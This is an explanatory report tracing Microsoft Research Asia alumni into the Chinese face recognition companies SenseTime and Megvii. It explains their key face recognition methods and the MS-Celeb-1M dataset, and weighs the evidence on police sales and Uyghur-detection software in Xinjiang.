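# Microsoft Research Asia alumni at SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese computer vision companies

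## From Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to the vision companies, 1998 to 2016

Microsoft opened the research laboratory Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. One of its teams worked on computer vision, which extracts information from images and video. In the 2010s several people who had worked or interned at the laboratory founded or joined Chinese companies that sell face recognition. The two best known are SenseTime, which Xiaoou Tang founded in 2014, and Megvii, which hired Jian Sun as its chief scientist in 2016. Both companies sold to Chinese police forces, and in October 2019 the US government restricted American exports to both over alleged human rights abuses in Xinjiang. These sales and restrictions are probably why people outside the field ask where the founders used to work.

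Both companies have links to Microsoft, but "founded by Microsoft alumni" describes neither well. Tang ran a group at the laboratory for just under three years, kept his university post in Hong Kong throughout, and built SenseTime mostly with people from that university. Sun worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, but joined Megvii nearly five years after it was founded.

### The laboratory and its students

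The laboratory began as Microsoft Research China. Its page (Microsoft Research, 1998) now lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, Hong Kong and Vancouver, and research in many fields besides vision. The Visual Computing Group is the relevant team here. Its members published computer vision research and passed some of it to Microsoft's product teams. Wei, a member for 12 years, says the products that used his work include Kinect Identity on the Xbox games console, the Windows Hello sign-in system, the Bing search engine and Office. So people at the laboratory had experience putting vision research into consumer products before any of them left for a start-up.

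Students did a good deal of the laboratory's work, and some came through a joint doctoral programme it has run with Chinese universities since it opened. According to Southeast University's brochure for applicants, *东南大学-微软亚洲研究院联合培养博士生项目* (2022), more than 200 students from 14 universities had joined by then. Supervisors from the university and the laboratory choose candidates in their third undergraduate year. Students spend the fourth year at the laboratory, where they write their undergraduate thesis, then return to the university for a year of doctoral classes. From the second doctoral year, one supervisor from each institution directs the research, and students spend three to four years of the doctorate at the laboratory. In total, a student could spend four or five years there without becoming a Microsoft employee.

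Ordinary internships could also be long. A mathematics professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University lists one in the Visual Computing Group from November 2005 to March 2008, under Jian Sun's supervision.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where Tang taught, had its own joint "key laboratory" with Microsoft under China's Ministry of Education. CUHK counted about 30 professors and 60 postgraduates in the team it had built there since 2005, and its students had won Microsoft fellowships every year since 2003. The partners unveiled the laboratory's plaque in Beijing in November 2008, during Microsoft Research Asia's tenth anniversary.

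The term "alumnus" is therefore imprecise. The laboratory's alumni association, founded in November 2016, admits former employees, interns and visiting scholars, according to Microsoft Research's *微软亚洲研究院院友会* (2024). An alumnus may have worked there for a decade or spent a few months there as a student, and the difference matters a lot for the face recognition companies.

### Xiaoou Tang between Hong Kong and Beijing

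Tang earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1996. He studied underwater robotics and computer vision there, according to *China 'AI dragon' SenseTime plunges...*, a Bloomberg report on his death (Chan and Cheng, 2023). He joined CUHK's Department of Information Engineering in 1998 and in 2001 founded its Multimedia Laboratory, which he had run for about four years when his involvement with Microsoft began.

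Tang Xiaoou became manager of the Visual Computing Group in Beijing in 2005. Some accounts have him leaving in 2007 and others in 2008, but 2008 is the better answer. The university's staff biography, CUHK's *TANG Xiaoou, Sean*, dates the job from 2005 to 2008. X-MOL's *汤晓鸥*, a less reliable third-party listing, dates it from March 2005 to January 2008. If those months are right, the disagreement is trivial, since 2007 was his last full year there.

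On paper, Tang never left his Hong Kong post while he worked at Microsoft. According to X-MOL, he became a full professor at CUHK in March 2005, the same month he started at Microsoft. His biography in the *Directors and Senior Management* chapter of SenseTime's 2021 share prospectus lists him in his Hong Kong post continuously from January 1998. It does not mention Microsoft, although it includes his ten months on the board of Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. Whatever the reason for the omission, SenseTime did not use the Microsoft connection to promote its share sale.

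### The haze paper of 2009

The university and the laboratory worked closely together, for example on a paper about removing haze from photographs. Kaiming He, Tang's doctoral student, wrote it with Tang and Jian Sun. It won the best paper award at the 2009 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's leading meetings. According to CUHK (2009), this was the first time in the conference's 25 years that Asians had won the prize.

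The problem is easy to state. He, Sun and Tang, in *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*, start from a standard model of a hazy picture:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

Here I is the colour the camera records at a pixel, J is the colour the scene would have in clear air, and A is the colour of the light the haze scatters towards the camera. The transmission t is the fraction of the scene's own light that gets through. It shrinks with distance, and depth is proportional to −ln t. Only I is known, so the equation alone is not enough to tell whether a pale pixel is a pale wall close by or a dark wall far off behind a lot of haze.

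Earlier methods dealt with this using extra information, such as a polarising filter, several photographs of the same place, a 3D model or hints from the user. The three authors instead used a regularity of outdoor photographs. In clear air, almost any small patch that is not sky contains at least one pixel that is nearly black in one of the three colour channels, because of something such as a shadow or a strongly coloured surface. That is the "dark channel" of the title. If the darkest value in a patch is well above zero, haze must account for most of the excess, whose size gives an estimate of t. After estimating A from the haziest part of the picture, one can solve for J and also obtain a rough depth map.

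The paper is useful here for its author list, though its subject has nothing to do with faces. Kaiming He and Tang listed CUHK as their affiliation, and Sun listed the laboratory, where Tang had stopped managing Sun's colleagues more than a year earlier. Kaiming He had also interned at the laboratory since 2007, the year he began his doctorate. The three continued to work together after the prize, and a longer journal version, submitted in December 2009, lists the same two affiliations. Tang founded SenseTime in 2014, and Sun joined its rival Megvii in 2016. Kaiming He later led the work on ResNet, an influential image recognition network, with Sun among his co-authors.

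### SenseTime comes out of Hong Kong

SenseTime's parent company was established in the Cayman Islands on 15 October 2014, according to *History and Corporate Structure*, another chapter of SenseTime's prospectus. Tang had left the laboratory almost seven years earlier. The prospectus also shows who joined the company, when, and from where.

Tang and Xu Bing joined SenseTime in October 2014. Xu Bing had been a doctoral student in Tang's Multimedia Laboratory since 2012. Yang Fan followed in December, after eight years as an engineer at Microsoft. Xu Li, the chief executive, arrived from the computer maker Lenovo in March 2015, but he had earlier earned his doctorate at CUHK and stayed there for almost three years as a postdoctoral fellow. Chan and Cheng write that he founded the company with Tang in 2014 while still a research scientist at Lenovo. This is consistent with the prospectus if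 he helped set up the company before he changed jobs. Wang Xiaogang, a CUHK professor and Tang's brother-in-law, joined in October 2016. The company now also names Lin Dahua as a co-founder. SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* records his master's degree from CUHK in 2006 and his teaching post there from August 2014.

SenseTime calls six people founders or co-founders. Five of them had studied or taught at CUHK. Yang Fan is the only one who came straight from Microsoft, and Tang is the only other one whose record includes a job there. In its obituary of Tang, who died on 15 December 2023, CUHK describes SenseTime as "one of the first AI unicorn companies from CUHK" (a unicorn is a start-up worth over a billion dollars). The staff list supports that claim, though a university has an obvious interest in making it. DeepID, the face verification method that Tang's group published in 2014, also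 came from Hong Kong.

The Beijing years had some lasting influence. Tang managed one of Microsoft's vision teams there and was still publishing with Sun afterwards. But if SenseTime grew out of any single institution, it was the Multimedia Laboratory.

### Megvii and the arrival of Jian Sun

Megvii, the older company, had much younger founders. Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu started it in October 2011 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, a few months after leaving Tsinghua University. All three had studied in the "Yao Class", a small and very selective computer science course that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao set up at Tsinghua in 2005. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) also credits three Tsinghua graduates with founding the company.

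Yin is the founder with a clear tie to the laboratory. According to Cortese's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus*, he began an internship there in his second year at Tsinghua and worked on face recognition, which gave him the idea for a company. MIT Technology Review's prize profile, *Qi Yin*, credits him with the world's most accurate face recognition system in 2011 and adds that Microsoft soon used the research in Windows and Xbox. Microsoft's use of the research is the more informative claim, because prize profiles often use superlatives loosely.

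Cortese mentions no internship for the other two founders. Tang Wenbin came to machine learning by mining data from social networks, and he coached China's team for the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils. Yang Mu had won a gold medal at the international olympiad. By this account, Yin was the only one of the three founders who had worked at the laboratory, and he was there as a student intern. Soon after the launch, he left for a doctorate at Columbia University in New York to learn about hardware. He returned after little more than a year, with a master's degree, to run Megvii full time.

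Jian Sun finished his doctorate at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 2003 and joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory that year as an associate researcher. Citing Sun's curriculum vitae, Deng (2022) reports in *Chinese AI giant Megvii's chief scientist Sun Jian dies at age 45* that he stayed with Microsoft for 13 years and rose to principal research manager and partner. He held 35 US patents, most from those years.

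Sources differ on where Sun worked at the end of his 13 years at Microsoft. Deng writes that he held his senior posts in the United States and returned to China to join Megvii. *Jian Sun 0001*, his entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, lists him at the Beijing laboratory until 2016. Both could be right if he transferred to the United States late, and in either case he probably spent most of the 13 years in Beijing.

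Sun joined Megvii in July 2016, according to Xu (2022), in *Chief Scientist at Chinese AI Unicorn Megvii Dies of Sudden Illness*. He started as chief scientist and head of research, set up Megvii Research, and led work on Brain++, the company's in-house system for building AI models. From 2019 he was also dean of the artificial intelligence college at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he had studied. He died of a sudden illness on 14 June 2022, at 45.

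It is a mistake to call Sun a founder, because Megvii already had a product, Face++, and had been trading for almost five years when he joined. He brought research seniority that its founders, three recent graduates, could hardly have supplied. Others from the laboratory also joined, including Yichen Wei, whose work contributed to Kinect and Windows Hello. Wei ran Megvii's research office in Shanghai for three years before leaving for a new employer in November 2021. He and Sun had spent a combined 25 years at Microsoft. The laboratory influenced Megvii mostly through hiring, well after the company had settled on its business.

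### Momenta and the remaining ties

Momenta, which makes software for self-driving cars, is linked to Microsoft's laboratory through its founder, Xudong Cao, but its links to SenseTime appear at least as strong. Cao was a researcher at the laboratory from November 2010 to October 2015. According to Momenta, his work there included search engines, cloud services for machine learning and cloud storage. He then spent ten months at SenseTime, where he led the development of face recognition for use over the internet, and founded Momenta in September 2016. Two of his three co-founders, Xia Yan and Sun Gang, also came from SenseTime.

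SenseTime's prospectus lists Yang Fan's employer from July 2006 to November 2014 as "Microsoft (China) Co., Ltd." and his title as research software development engineer. The title suggests that he worked on a research team, most likely at the Beijing laboratory, but the prospectus names only the company.

Zhu Long and Lin Chenxi founded Yitu, another face recognition company, in Shanghai in 2012. Zhou Xi, who came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded CloudWalk, also a face recognition company, in 2015.

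The table sets out the documented ties, with staff and interns kept apart.

| Person | Role at the company | Tie to the laboratory | Source for the tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaoou Tang | Founder of SenseTime, 2014 | Employee: head of the Visual Computing Group, 2005 to 2008 | CUHK |
| Yang Fan | Co-founder of SenseTime, from December 2014 | Employee of Microsoft in China, 2006 to 2014; the laboratory is likely but not named | SenseTime |
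| Yin Qi | Co-founder of Megvii, 2011 | Intern, from his second year at university | Cortese |
| Jian Sun | Chief scientist of Megvii from July 2016, not a founder | Employee, from 2003; 13 years at Microsoft | Deng |
| Yichen Wei | Director of Megvii's Shanghai research office, not a founder | Employee: Visual Computing Group, 12 years | Wei |
| Xudong Cao | Founder of Momenta, 2016, after ten months at SenseTime | Employee: researcher, November 2010 to October 2015 | Momenta |

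## How the laboratory's methods became face recognition products, 2012 to 2018

The clearest technical link between Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and the face recognition companies is a method for comparing two faces. Jian Sun's group at the laboratory published it in 2012, and Xiaoou Tang's group in Hong Kong used the method in its own system two years later. Sun's 2015 work on residual networks had far more influence on the field, but any company could use it, so it is weaker evidence of a special tie to one of them.

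### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system usually works in five steps. First, it detects the face in the picture. Second, it aligns the face by finding landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and turning, scaling and shifting the picture until they sit in standard positions. Third, it converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that should vary little between photographs of one person and a lot between different people. Fourth, it compares that vector with one from another picture and gives the pair a similarity score. Fifth, it treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person.

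*Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) describes a face recognition system called DeepID2. (This Sun is Yi Sun of CUHK, not Jian Sun.) The system finds 21 landmarks, aligns the face and cuts out 25 patches that differ in position, scale and colour channel. Neural networks, which learn their settings from example photographs, turn each patch into 160 numbers. The system then compresses the combined 4,000 numbers to 180 before comparing faces. In 2014 a single graphics card needed 35 milliseconds to extract the features of one face.

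Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the system accepts two different people as one, but it also makes the system miss more genuine pairs. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a false match.

The same vectors are used for two tasks. Face verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Face identification is a one-to-many search that compares one face with a gallery of stored faces, as when police try to identify an unknown suspect from a photograph. Identification is essentially verification repeated for every face in the gallery, and it is much harder because each stored face adds another chance of a false match.

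### Joint Bayesian, the laboratory's comparison step

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Face Revisited*, worked on the comparison step. Three of the five authors were at the laboratory: Jian Sun, Fang Wen and Xudong Cao, who later founded Momenta. Their method, Joint Bayesian, starts from a simple assumption about any face vector x:

x = μ + ε

Here μ is the person's identity, which stays the same in every photograph, and ε is the variation within one person that comes from lighting, pose and expression. The authors assume that the two are independent and that each follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around zero. They estimate how widely each one spreads from a large set of labelled photographs. The score for a pair of faces is then a log ratio:

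r(x₁, x₂) = log [ P(x₁, x₂ | same person) / P(x₁, x₂ | different people) ]

Two photographs of one person have the same μ, so their vectors should be correlated, but if the photographs show different people, the vectors should be unrelated. The score measures which case fits the pair better.

Earlier Bayesian methods lost information by using only the difference between the two vectors, x₁ − x₂. Suppose a face were a single number, with identity and within-person variation each having a variance of 1. The difference is zero whether two photographs both measure 0, the average, or both measure 3, so the older methods must score the two pairs equally. Under the joint model, the first pair of measurements is only about 1.2 times as likely if the photographs show the same person as if they show different people, while the second is about 5 times as likely. The second pair is stronger evidence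 of a match because strangers are less likely to share a rare feature than an average one.

The formula also requires little computation when a new face arrives, because a system can do most of the arithmetic in advance, once for each stored face.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 99,773 photographs of 2,995 people and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). This public test consists of 3,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and 3,000 that show different people, nearly all of them public figures. The model judged 92.4% of the pairs correctly, with about 456 errors.

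One of the two kinds of facial feature behind that score came from a 2010 face recognition paper by Zhimin Cao, Qi Yin, Tang and Jian Sun. Tang later founded SenseTime and Yin co-founded Megvii. Sun became Megvii's chief scientist, and Cao also worked there.

### DeepID and the contest on LFW

Tang's team used Joint Bayesian as the comparison step in DeepID2. Sun, Wang and Tang cite the 2012 paper for the model, train it on their own vectors and compare its log ratio with a threshold. The first DeepID system, from earlier in 2014, also used Joint Bayesian, according to the Megvii paper *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015). *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning* (2015) describes Joint Bayesian as the most widely used method of its kind on features from neural networks.

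Joint Bayesian contributed less as the vectors improved. The Hong Kong team trained its networks on two tasks. One was to name the person in a photograph out of 8,192 people, which pushes different people's vectors apart. The other was to pull together the vectors of photographs of the same person. With a single network trained only on the naming task, Joint Bayesian scored 92.73% on LFW, against 86.43% for a plain distance between vectors. Training on both tasks nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 95.12% and 94.95% respectively.

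Megvii's researchers collected 5 million labelled photographs of about 20,000 people, mostly celebrities, and found that with this much data, Joint Bayesian and several other refinements added little. They used a plain distance measure instead. The laboratory's method contributed to Tang's 2014 systems, but Megvii could do without it by 2015, more than a year before Sun arrived.

In 2014 the leading groups were competing for fractions of a percentage point on LFW. Facebook's DeepFace reached 97.35%. Lu and Tang (2014) reported 98.52% in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. GaussianFace was a probabilistic model without a deep neural network, and its advantage came from learning on four photograph collections besides LFW. One version's accuracy rose from 89.33% without them to 97.79% with all four. GaussianFace also adapted facial features from a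 2013 paper by Jian Sun's group. In a separate paper, Lu and Tang (2014) credited Joint Bayesian with fixing one of the two main weaknesses of the older Bayesian approach.

| System | Developer | LFW accuracy | Approximate errors in 6,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Bayesian, 2012 | Microsoft Research Asia and university co-authors | 92.4% | 456 |
| DeepFace, 2014 | Facebook | 97.35% | 159 |
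| GaussianFace, 2014 | CUHK | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2, 2014 | CUHK | 99.15% | 51 |
| Megvii's system, 2015 | Megvii | 99.50% | 30 |

The claim to have beaten people applied only to cropped faces, on which human volunteers scored 97.53% and GaussianFace scored higher. When the volunteers saw the whole picture, including hair, clothes and background, they scored 99.20%, slightly above DeepID2. Lu and Tang themselves wrote that passing the human score "may only be symbolically significant".

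### Residual learning

Jian Sun's best-known work at the laboratory was on recognizing objects in general. The standard test was ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and errs if the right label is not among its five best guesses. In February 2015 Sun, Kaiming He and two interns, Xiangyu Zhang and Shaoqing Ren, reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, compared with an estimated 5.1% for people. They did not conclude that machines saw better than people. In Eckel's article on Microsoft's site, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Sun explains that computers were better at telling breeds of sheep apart, while people never confuse a sheep with a cow.

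Ten months later the same four researchers solved a problem in which adding layers to a deep neural network made it less accurate. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Adding layers should never make it worse, because the extra ones could simply copy their input. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one made more errors, 28.54% against 27.94% when only the first guess counted. It also did worse on the photographs it had trained on, so the problem was not that it had memorised them. The training procedure was failing to find a good solution that certainly existed.

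Their remedy was to add each block's input back to its output:

output = F(x) + x

The layers in the block now learn only F(x), the change to make to x. If the block should leave x unchanged, training can push F(x) towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers. With these shortcuts and no extra parameters, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The researchers then trained networks of this kind, called ResNets, with up to 152 layers. A combination of several ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57% on the five-guess measure.

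Face recognition researchers soon adopted ResNet, including those at SenseTime, the rival of Sun's new company, Megvii. *Consensus-Driven Propagation in Massive Unlabeled Data for Face Recognition* (2018), from SenseTime's joint laboratory with CUHK, tested nine network designs on faces, including four ResNets. SenseTime didn't need anyone from Microsoft to use the method, because it had been public for years.

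### What Sun's team built at Megvii

Very deep networks need a lot of computing power, which is a problem on phones and in cameras. In *ShuffleNet*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to shrink the residual design for such devices. Sun was a co-author. The first author, Xiangyu Zhang, was the former intern from the ResNet team and was by then also at Megvii.

A network of this kind holds its intermediate results in channels, each mapping where some visual feature appears in the picture. Much of the computing goes into mixing every channel with every other. ShuffleNet divides the channels into groups and mixes them only within a group. This alone would stop information from passing between groups, so the network reorders the channels before the next step. It also filters each channel separately in the middle of the block.

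The saving is large. For a block with c input channels, m channels in its narrow middle part and g groups, the number of operations at each position in the picture is:

- ResNet: 2cm + 9m²
- ShuffleNet: 2cm/g + 9m

With 240 input channels, 60 in the middle and three groups, ResNet needs 61,200 operations and ShuffleNet 10,140, about a sixth as many. The designers could use the saving to add channels. With roughly 38 million operations per picture, ShuffleNet's first guess was wrong for 41.6% of ImageNet pictures, against 48.8% for a ResNet-style network. On an ARM processor, the type most phones use, it ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet, an older network of comparable accuracy. These tests covered objects, not faces, but the same limit on computing power applies to any camera that analyses pictures on the spot.

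ShuffleNet reduced the computation needed to run neural networks. Training them takes more computation, and Megvii had its Brain++ platform for that. *GridFace* (Zhou, Cao and Sun, 2018), a paper by Megvii's face researchers, used about 10 million photographs of 200,000 people, taken from social networks.

GridFace improves the alignment step. Ordinary alignment moves the face as a whole, which does little for a head turned to one side. GridFace divides the face into 64 cells and warps each one towards a frontal view, and it learns the warping together with the recognition. On LFW, accuracy rose slightly, from 99.15% to 99.70%. A test on Megvii's own photographs was much closer to real use. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the share of genuine pairs that the system accepted rose from 63.4% to 72.7%, so it still missed more than a quarter of them.

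### From test pairs to a gallery of millions

Megvii had found a similar gap three years earlier. After scoring 99.50% on LFW, Zhou, Cao and Yin tried the same system on photographs of Chinese people from a setting that imitated real identity checks. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the system recognised only 66% of the pairs that showed the same person. People could resolve 90% of the cases in which it failed. The researchers blamed the training data, which consisted mostly of young, smiling celebrities in make-up and included few pictures of the same person at different ages.

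The reason for such a strict threshold is simple arithmetic. For one search:

expected false matches = false match rate × gallery size

At a false match rate of 0.85%, a search of 10,000 faces produces 85 false matches on average. (DeepID2's total error on LFW was also 0.85%, but that figure includes missed pairs, so it is not a false match rate.) At a rate of one in a million, a search of 10 million faces still produces 10. A live camera system that checks 100,000 passers-by a day against a watch list of 10,000 people makes a billion comparisons, so at the same rate it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. These averages assume that the people in the gallery are no more alike than those in the test. A gallery with many relatives would produce more false matches.

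LFW cannot measure rates this low. It has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system with no false matches on the test might have a true false-match rate of one in 10,000 or one in a billion. Verification scores can also hide large differences in search performance. In the comparison compiled for the GridFace paper, DeepFace scored 97.35% on LFW verification but only 44.5% when it had to find people in a gallery and reject strangers, with false alarms held to 1%. GridFace scored 94.1% on that task.

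*MegaFace* (2015) introduced a harder public test, in which a system must find the right face among up to a million others. In the 2018 paper from SenseTime's joint laboratory, the best network trained on fully labelled data ranked the right person first in 84.7% of these searches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most useful tests, because it measures searches directly and on a large scale. In 2018 NIST reported that algorithms from at least 28 developers outperformed the best algorithm of late 2013. The most accurate algorithms had error rates below 0.2% with good portrait photographs and a gallery of 12 million people. A year later NIST reported that the best miss rates were near 0.1%. But for at least 5% of images, the algorithms ranked the right person first with a score so low that a human had to decide whether the match was real.

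That last result matters for how police use a search. NIST (2020) distinguishes investigation, in which the system returns a list of candidates without applying a threshold, from identification, in which only scores above a threshold count. A miss rate near 0.1% for the top candidate does not measure how often the system names someone when the right person is not in the gallery.

According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), the Japanese company NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of people while limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000. If the gallery held 12 million people, that would mean roughly one false match in 12 billion comparisons, far better than the one in a million used above. The same article lists SenseTime among the strong performers, and Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*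 placed a new Megvii algorithm among the top 22 vendors in July 2023. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it led most of NIST's search tests, the largest of which still used 12 million people. It had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

The best systems can now search a country-sized gallery of good portraits with very few errors, but their accuracy on portraits is a poor predictor of their accuracy on blurred faces from street cameras.

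### Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset

Microsoft also supplied training data to these companies and others. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people and a list of one million names. The largest public collection until then had about 500,000 photographs. The researchers wanted programs that could recognise a million celebrities, for uses such as image search and captions. They give their affiliation as Microsoft Research and do not mention the Beijing laboratory, so the dataset connects the companies to Microsoft but not clearly to the alumni's former workplace.

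Microsoft took the photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, found that the people named included journalists, academics and activists as well as celebrities in the usual sense, and that several were critics of surveillance.

Harvey traced the data set's users through their research papers. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, lists SenseTime, Megvii, Alibaba, IBM, Panasonic, Nvidia, Hitachi and Microsoft itself as users. Harvey also found a paper that researchers at Microsoft in Asia wrote with colleagues from China's National University of Defense Technology, which the military controls.

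The SenseTime-linked team cleaned Microsoft's collection of photographs and added more people from the web, which gave it about 7 million images of 385,000 people. (Harvey describes the 7 million as an addition to Microsoft's data, but the team's paper gives it as the total.) Megvii trained some versions of GridFace on Microsoft's photographs and others on its own. The best versions scored 99.68% and 99.70% on LFW, so Megvii did just as well on that test without Microsoft's data. Microsoft's dataset probably helped the companies' researchers, but they were working on face recognition before it existed, since DeepID2 and Megvii's 99.50% system are both older.

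Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, after the Financial Times reported in April on who was using it. *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* (Roberts, 2019) dates the withdrawal to April, while Harvey gives both April and May. Microsoft said the site was for academic purposes, a former employee had run it and "the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that the company's lawyers were worried about European data protection law, which restricts the use of biometric data. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem.

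The withdrawal had little effect, because copies were already on computers around the world. By June 2019 the files were circulating again on a file-sharing site for academic data, and that November Microsoft researchers published a paper that used them.

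## Police contracts and the evidence from Xinjiang, 2015 to 2021

SenseTime has acknowledged that Chinese police use its software, and Megvii has promoted its own for public security. The dispute is mainly about Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of China's 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Since late 2016 the authorities there have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives estimates of up to a million people held in "political education" camps. The Chinese government describes the camps as training centres that counter extremism.

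A leaked test report shows that Megvii's software could pick out Uyghur faces, and the US government makes a similar claim about SenseTime. There is less evidence that police in Xinjiang used either company's products. The strongest evidence is that SenseTime co-owned a policing business with a Xinjiang supplier. The best-known accusation against Megvii was wrong, and the organisation that made it corrected it.

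### What the companies sold to police

Several Chinese police forces have used SenseTime's SenseFace and SenseTotem systems to find suspects in video footage. According to *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins 2020), the company told the New Yorker in 2018 that it worked with public security bureaus, as China's police forces are known. In September 2019 its chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg News that police had bought its technology through third parties. A spokesperson added that some government contracts came through state-owned companies working on "smart city" projects. A company that sells through intermediaries may not know how the final customer uses its software, which makes it hard to promise that nobody misuses it.

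SenseTime reports its sales to cities separately, as Smart City, which gives a rough idea of how much this business mattered to the company. Smart City's users are mostly municipal governments and their departments.

| Period | Smart City revenue, million yuan | Share of SenseTime's revenue | Cities served at end of period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 530 | 29% | 21 |
| 2019 | 1,271 | 42% | 47 |
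| 2020 | 1,369 | 40% | 94 |
| First half of 2021 | 786 | 48% | 119 |

The half-year figure is a poor guide to the trend, because the share for the first half of 2020 was only 27%. The table also gives little information about the police. Some of the cities were outside China, and the software, SenseFoundry, also monitors public facilities and tracks the effects of natural disasters. City governments provided about two-fifths of SenseTime's revenue in 2019 and 2020, but how much of that came from police forces is unknown.

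Megvii had a line of products for cities too, which it called City IoT (for "internet of things").

### Software that picks out Uyghurs

In April 2019 Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times that Chinese police were using face recognition to identify Uyghurs on surveillance cameras and record their movements, including in cities far from Xinjiang. He drew on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, and the newspaper reviewed police databases, procurement documents and the companies' advertising. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) summarises the article and its evidence.

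An ethnicity classifier assigns a single face to a category, much as other programs estimate age or sex, whereas face verification and identification compare one face with another. The classifier needs no stored photograph of the person, so police can use it on strangers. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) adds that the systems mark the records of people who appear to be Uyghur and make those records searchable.

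Police were using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and in the coastal province of Fujian. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, a system ran 500,000 checks in one month on whether residents were Uyghur, or about 12 a minute. A resident who passed a camera every day would be counted many times. Because the city has very few Uyghurs, the system would produce about 5,000 false alerts a month if it mislabelled 1% of non-Uyghur faces.

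Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. Police in Shaanxi province, for instance, asked for cameras that could distinguish Uyghurs from non-Uyghurs. Mozur also found that police were screening for drug users, people with mental illness and petitioners, who bring complaints to the authorities. China's Ministry of Public Security did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

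This is strong evidence about the police because procurement documents record what the buyers asked for. Later research by IPVM, a website that covers the surveillance industry, supports it. Hawkins cites an IPVM study that found at least eight police projects aimed at detecting Uyghurs, and by December 2020 IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) listed a dozen departments.

The evidence about any one company is weaker. The China Project lists Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and the camera maker Hikvision as having worked on the technology, but does not link any of them to a particular police force. Judging SenseTime or Megvii requires evidence about that company's own products.

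### The "Uyghur alert" in Megvii's software

For Megvii, that evidence is a test report dated 8 January 2018. IPVM found it on the European website of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei had marked the report confidential, but it could be found through a Google search. The test checked whether Huawei's and Megvii's products worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied software for recognising faces in live video. The system ran on chips from the American company Nvidia.

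The report lists a "Uyghur alert" among dozens of basic functions of Megvii's software and records a pass for it. The software also passed a separate test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity. The Washington Post, which worked with IPVM on the story, described a system that could scan a crowd, estimate each person's age, sex and ethnicity, and send an alarm to the authorities, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020).

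Neither company denied that the document was genuine, as The Standard reported in *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs*. Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked for comment. The company said this was only a test that had not been used in the real world, and that it supplied general-purpose equipment. It later called the document's language "completely unacceptable" in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. China's foreign ministry dismissed the story as slander and said face recognition in China did not target any ethnic group.

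Megvii said that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. The statement is hard to believe because the software would have needed to label faces as Uyghur for the alert to work. The claim about targeting would be defensible if the alert was a general filter that somebody had set to "Uyghur" for the test.

The report does not mention whether anyone deployed the software, or where. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product and listed a completed joint test by the two companies, but IPVM could not establish that this was the same test. IPVM concludes that the collaboration is further proof that many Chinese face recognition companies are "deeply implicated in Uyghur repression". This document alone does not support that conclusion, because it shows that the function existed and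 worked in a test but not that it had a customer.

Jian Sun was already running Megvii's research at the time of the test. IPVM does not mention him, and we cannot tell from his position alone whether he worked on the ethnicity function or knew of it.

The prospectus for Megvii's attempted share sale in 2019 listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of Megvii's AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had declined the invitation before the committee first met. His account is a reason to give Megvii's unsupported statements less weight, though it has no bearing on the alert.

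### SenseTime's patent applications

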